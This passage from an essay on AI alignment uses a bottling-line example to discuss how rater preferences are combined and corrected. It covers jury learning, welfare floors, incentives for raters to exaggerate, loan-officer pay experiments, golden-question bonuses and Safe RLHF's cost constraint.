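3. Software repeatedly draws annotators who fit those descriptions, predicts their ratings, and combines them into a verdict.

A developer can vary the jury with the comment, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment mentions #MeToo. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

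On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding information about the annotators' groups reduced the error to 0.81, and the jury model, which also models each annotator, reduced it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that beliefs predict toxicity ratings better than race does. The standard classifier was worst at predicting Black annotators' ratings, with an error of 1.12, compared with 0.65 for the jury model.

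Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and could analyze 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the juries changed 14% of the verdicts. Most of the moderators tried to give more seats to groups that the sample comments attacked. The study shows that the choice of jury affects the verdicts, but not that the changed verdicts were better.

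The result also depends on how votes are combined. Suppose a jury of 12 operators and customers considers the 20% bottle. Each operator prefers running by 0.42 points. Each customer, who bears all of the harm and none of the downtime, prefers stopping by 3.8. Stopping the line takes seven customers if the majority decides, but only two if the jury averages the scores, as Gordon and colleagues' juries do. Averaging gives strong preferences more weight, but it also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

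### Limits on harm and the incentive to exaggerate

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate what each rule for combining preferences does to each person. They describe every option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. For a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, they define

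impact = average of (features of A − features of B) × (chance of choosing A − ½)

A person's welfare is the sum of the numbers in this list, each multiplied by the weight that person gives the corresponding feature. A welfare of zero means the person does as well as they would if the system tossed a coin.

For the 20% bottle, stopping adds an average of 0.8 needless stops and removes 0.2 escaped cracks. A system that always stops therefore has an impact of 0.4 needless stops and −0.1 escaped cracks. The operator, who feels costs of 1 for each needless stop and 1.9 for each escaped crack, gets −0.4 + 0.19 = −0.21. A customer who feels only the 19 units of harm from each escaped crack gets 1.9. If the system always keeps running, the signs reverse, and the customer gets −1.9.

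Since welfare is linear in impact, a developer can maximize total welfare while guaranteeing that no person or group falls below a chosen floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below the floor. A floor of zero for customers would rule out a system that usually lets these bottles through.

Floors can greatly reduce combined welfare. If every bottle is like this one, and neither the operator nor the customer may do worse than with a coin toss, the only permitted system tosses a coin. Their combined welfare then falls from 1.69 to 0. A real system makes many kinds of choices, so it can often compensate the operator in other choices, perhaps by stopping less for bottles that are almost certainly intact.

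Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated these effects for 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. Some annotators did worse under ordinary RLHF than they would have with a coin toss, and some did worse even under a system that maximized total welfare. Floors prevented this but reduced average welfare, and tighter floors reduced it more. The reduction came from a small number of people who needed the protection. The researchers used preferences fitted to past choices and did not train a chatbot. The guarantee doesn't cover harms missing from the list of features.

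Raters can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. An operator whose honest marks would favor running the 20% bottle 60% of the time could mark "keep running" every time. If that operator supplies a tenth of the marks, the share in favor of running rises by four percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, raters in ordinary RLHF always gain by exaggerating their preferences, and the more they exaggerate, the more they gain.

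Two rules remove the incentive to exaggerate. One is to hold a vote on each type of case and count only which side people are on. The other is to follow the preference of a randomly chosen person. Ordinary RLHF also removes the incentive if all raters always choose the option they prefer, because then they can't exaggerate.

But these rules ignore how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random person's preference can produce an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst cases occur when a large majority has a weak preference and a few people have a very strong opposing one. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined because none had this pattern. This pattern is likely to appear when many operators dislike a restart and a few customers could get hurt, so a rule that stops operators from exaggerating could also stop customers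 from expressing how strongly they object.

### Victims nobody can identify in advance

A minimum standard for how well a model serves each person protects only people whose preferences the developer has collected. A comment that attacks a group often names the group, so moderators can include its members on the panel that judges the comment. But nobody knows in advance who will drink from a cracked bottle, so a developer can't seek out that person's preferences.

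Feedback could come from a random sample of everyone who might be affected. A regular buyer of the company's drinks pays a tiny share of the cost of every restart through the price and bears a tiny share of the risk from every crack. If the two shares are equal, the buyer has the right threshold, 5%. In practice, people may notice the price but ignore the tiny risk.

Random samples work less well when a few people bear most of the risk. People with a controlling partner are much more likely than others to have someone recover their deleted messages, but a representative panel would usually outvote them. A charity that helps such people could speak for them because it knows what happened in past cases. But the charity gains little when the chatbot helps an honest user, so it may favor refusing too often. It might be safer to ask the charity only how much harm the spying does, and to ask ordinary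 users how much a refusal harms them. Gordon and colleagues don't test such arrangements. Neither do Wojtowicz and colleagues, who say that who should set the weights and floors is a question of governance.

### Giving raters a stake

A bank's loan officers have a problem much like the operator's. They decide whether to approve a loan, but the bank bears most of the loss if the borrower defaults. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper asked experienced loan officers in India to make 14,675 decisions on real loan applications under different reward schemes.

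Loan officers who were paid for each loan they approved made more loans, but the average quality was lower. When officers were rewarded for good loans and penalized for defaults, they examined applications more carefully and caught more bad loans, while approving only slightly fewer overall. Compared with a scheme that rewarded good loans but didn't penalize defaults, the scheme with penalties raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size. Paying by volume lowered profit per loan by up to 5%.

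The experiment also found two limits on such schemes:

- **Delay.** When officers had to wait three months for their incentive pay, measures of their effort fell by 5% to 14%, and loan quality fell by less. A bonus that depends on customers' complaints would have to wait too.
- **Caution.** Making officers liable for more of the losses led them to work harder and lend more conservatively, but it had only a moderate effect on profit. A rater can become much more careful without making much better decisions.

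Cole and colleagues also found that officers under permissive incentives rated the same loans as significantly less risky than officers paid for performance did. Volume pay inflated the ratings by up to 0.3 standard deviations. A bank that relied on those ratings would underestimate the risk of its worst loans. Downtime could distort operators' estimates of the chance of a crack in the same way.

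The threshold formula shows how large a stake the operator would need. The operator already feels a cost of 1 for a needless stop and 1.9 for an escaped crack. A fine of 17.1 for each escaped crack would raise the cost of an escape to 19 and lower the threshold to 5%. A payment of 0.9 for each needless stop would have the same effect on the threshold, because the felt costs would then be 0.1 and 1.9, which have the same ratio. The payment has practical advantages over the fine. The plant can inspect a bottle as soon as the line stops, whereas an escaped crack may take weeks to surface or never be traced. The payment also doesn't require the operator to cover a customer's medical bills.

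People may respond less than the formula predicts, as they did in the payoff experiments. An operator whose threshold shifts from even odds only a third as far as predicted, measured in log odds, would need a cost ratio of 19³, or 6,859 to 1, to reach the 5% threshold. If the plant set fines that high, a colleague who responded fully would stop the line whenever the chance of a crack exceeded about 0.015%. Because one fine won't suit everyone, the plant would have to watch how operators behave and adjust the payments.

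Research on paying annotators mostly aims to increase their effort instead. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a contract with a base wage and a bonus for doing well on "golden questions", whose answers the company already knows. They recommend golden questions that have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In experiments with online workers, these questions revealed annotators' behavior better than standard attention checks did.

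A golden question with a certain answer can catch somebody who clicks at random but not the operator, because anyone would stop for a bottle that is 90% likely to be cracked and run one with a 1% chance. The operator's marks are wrong only when the chance of a crack is between 5% and 34.5%, where the right answer depends on how much the customer's harm counts. To catch those errors, the company would have to include uncertain cases and decide the right answers from the full costs.

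Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose monitoring whether annotators agree with themselves and basing bonuses on the results. Such bonuses would also reward the operator, who gives the same answer every time.

The company could pay annotators according to how well the final system performs, but Liu, Cai and colleagues consider this infeasible for language models. Developers mix data from many people and from other AI systems, so they can't trace the system's performance back to one annotator.

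### Keeping judgments of harm separate

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers about harm and helpfulness separately. The workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe or unsafe. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is judged more helpful and a refusal less harmful.

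The helpfulness choices train a reward model, R. The harm judgments train a cost model, C, whose score is above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones. The training objective is

maximize average R, subject to average C ≤ 0

To solve this, the researchers maximize average R − λ × average C, where λ is a penalty that changes during training. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives harm more weight, and falls when the system meets the limit, which shifts weight back to helpfulness.

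Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, and repeated the process three times, adding new harmful requests in the second and third rounds. The share of harmful replies to their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo scores based on human evaluators' comparisons imply that they would prefer the final chatbot to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

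Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. A chatbot trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its safety improved much less.

The researchers also tried seven fixed values of the penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, while moderate values improved both, but less than the adjustable penalty did. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and the chatbot is tiny by current standards. Meta's experiment with heart ratings used fixed weights, and OpenAI's rule-based rewards and safe-completion training also combine separate scores into one number.

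A limit of zero still works when raters make the operator's kind of mistake and understate harm, as long as they recognize that there is harm. Suppose every cost score shrinks to a tenth of its proper size. A weighted sum would then give harm a tenth of its proper weight. The limit would exclude the same systems as before, because a tenth of a positive number is still positive, and λ would rise tenfold to compensate. But if crowdworkers forget the partner and label an answer to the phone question safe, the zero point moves and the limit no longer protects anyone.

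A limit also implies a trade-off between harm and needless stops, even if nobody states it. Suppose that out of 1,000 bottles, 900 have a 1% chance of being cracked and 100 have a 20% chance. If the plant never stops, 29 cracks escape on average. A limit of 10 requires it to stop for 95 of the riskier bottles, with four needless stops for each crack caught. A limit of 5 requires it to stop for all 100 and for 400 of the others, with 99 needless stops for each additional crack caught. If an escaped crack is as bad as 19 needless stops, the plant should stop for all the riskier bottles and none of the others, which lets nine cracks escape. Customers and regulators can understand and check a limit of nine cracks per 1,000 bottles, but somebody still has to weigh escaped cracks against needless stops to choose it.

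Averages can hide dangerous answers. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, so together they meet the limit. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for every individual answer and relaxed it to an average because the stricter version was hard to train. Later work tightens or changes the constraint in several ways:

- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) counts an answer as safe only if its own cost is zero or less.
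- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and aims to meet it with high confidence.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for violating the constraint.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while it generates an answer.

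These methods enforce a limit on the cost model's scores, so they can't limit harm that those scores don't reflect.

### Adding the missing cost back

A company that knows what the operator overlooks can correct the reward directly. For the 20% bottle, the operator's felt costs give running a score of −0.38 and stopping a score of −0.8. The missing nine-tenths of the customer's expected harm comes to

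0.9 × 0.2 × 19 = 3.42

Subtracting this from the score for running gives −3.8, its score under full costs. Stopping then leads by 3 points, and the predicted preference for it rises from 40% to 95%.

The general correction also allows for raters who feel only part of the cost of a false alarm:

corrected lead = felt lead + (1 − b) × p × C_FN − (1 − a) × (1 − p) × C_FP

The lead is the score for intervening minus the score for not intervening. The other symbols mean the same as in the threshold formula, where a is the share of a false alarm's cost that the rater feels and b is the share of a missed harm's cost that the rater feels. The company should apply the correction to the reward model's scores, because it can't add 3.42 to a single mark of "right" or "wrong".

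The correction depends on several numbers that the company may get wrong. This table shows the threshold for stopping the line after each mistake, when the right threshold is 5%:

| The company's mistake | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Makes no correction | 34.5% |
| Puts the cost of an escaped crack at 5 instead of 19 | 13.5% |
| Estimates every chance of a crack at half its true value | 8.7% |
| Assumes operators feel a tenth of the harm when they feel half | 3.6% |
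| Estimates every chance of a crack at double its true value | 2.7% |
| Puts the cost of an escaped crack at 190 instead of 19 | 0.6% |

Most of these corrections are much better than doing nothing. The last one is nearly as bad as doing nothing, because the company counts the customer's harm at about nine times its actual size instead of a tenth of it.

Errors that affect only some bottles can be more serious. Suppose a streak of water makes the company's model estimate a 20% chance of a crack when the real chance is 2%. The operator correctly prefers to keep running, by 0.94 points. The correction adds 3.42 points to the score for stopping, so the system now scores stopping about 2.5 points above running. If a bottle instead has a 20% chance of being cracked but the model estimates 2%, the correction adds only 0.34 points, and the bottle still ships.

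The plant could use returned bottles to make estimates that don't depend on the operator's marks, but customers don't return every cracked bottle. It could also inspect a random sample of the bottles it is about to ship, which would reveal cracks that nobody flagged.

A company with reliable estimates of the probability and both costs could calculate when to stop the line without asking the operator to weigh them. Correcting the marks is worthwhile only if they contain something the company doesn't know. For example, a restart may take much longer than usual when a particular valve sticks, and the operator is most likely to know this.
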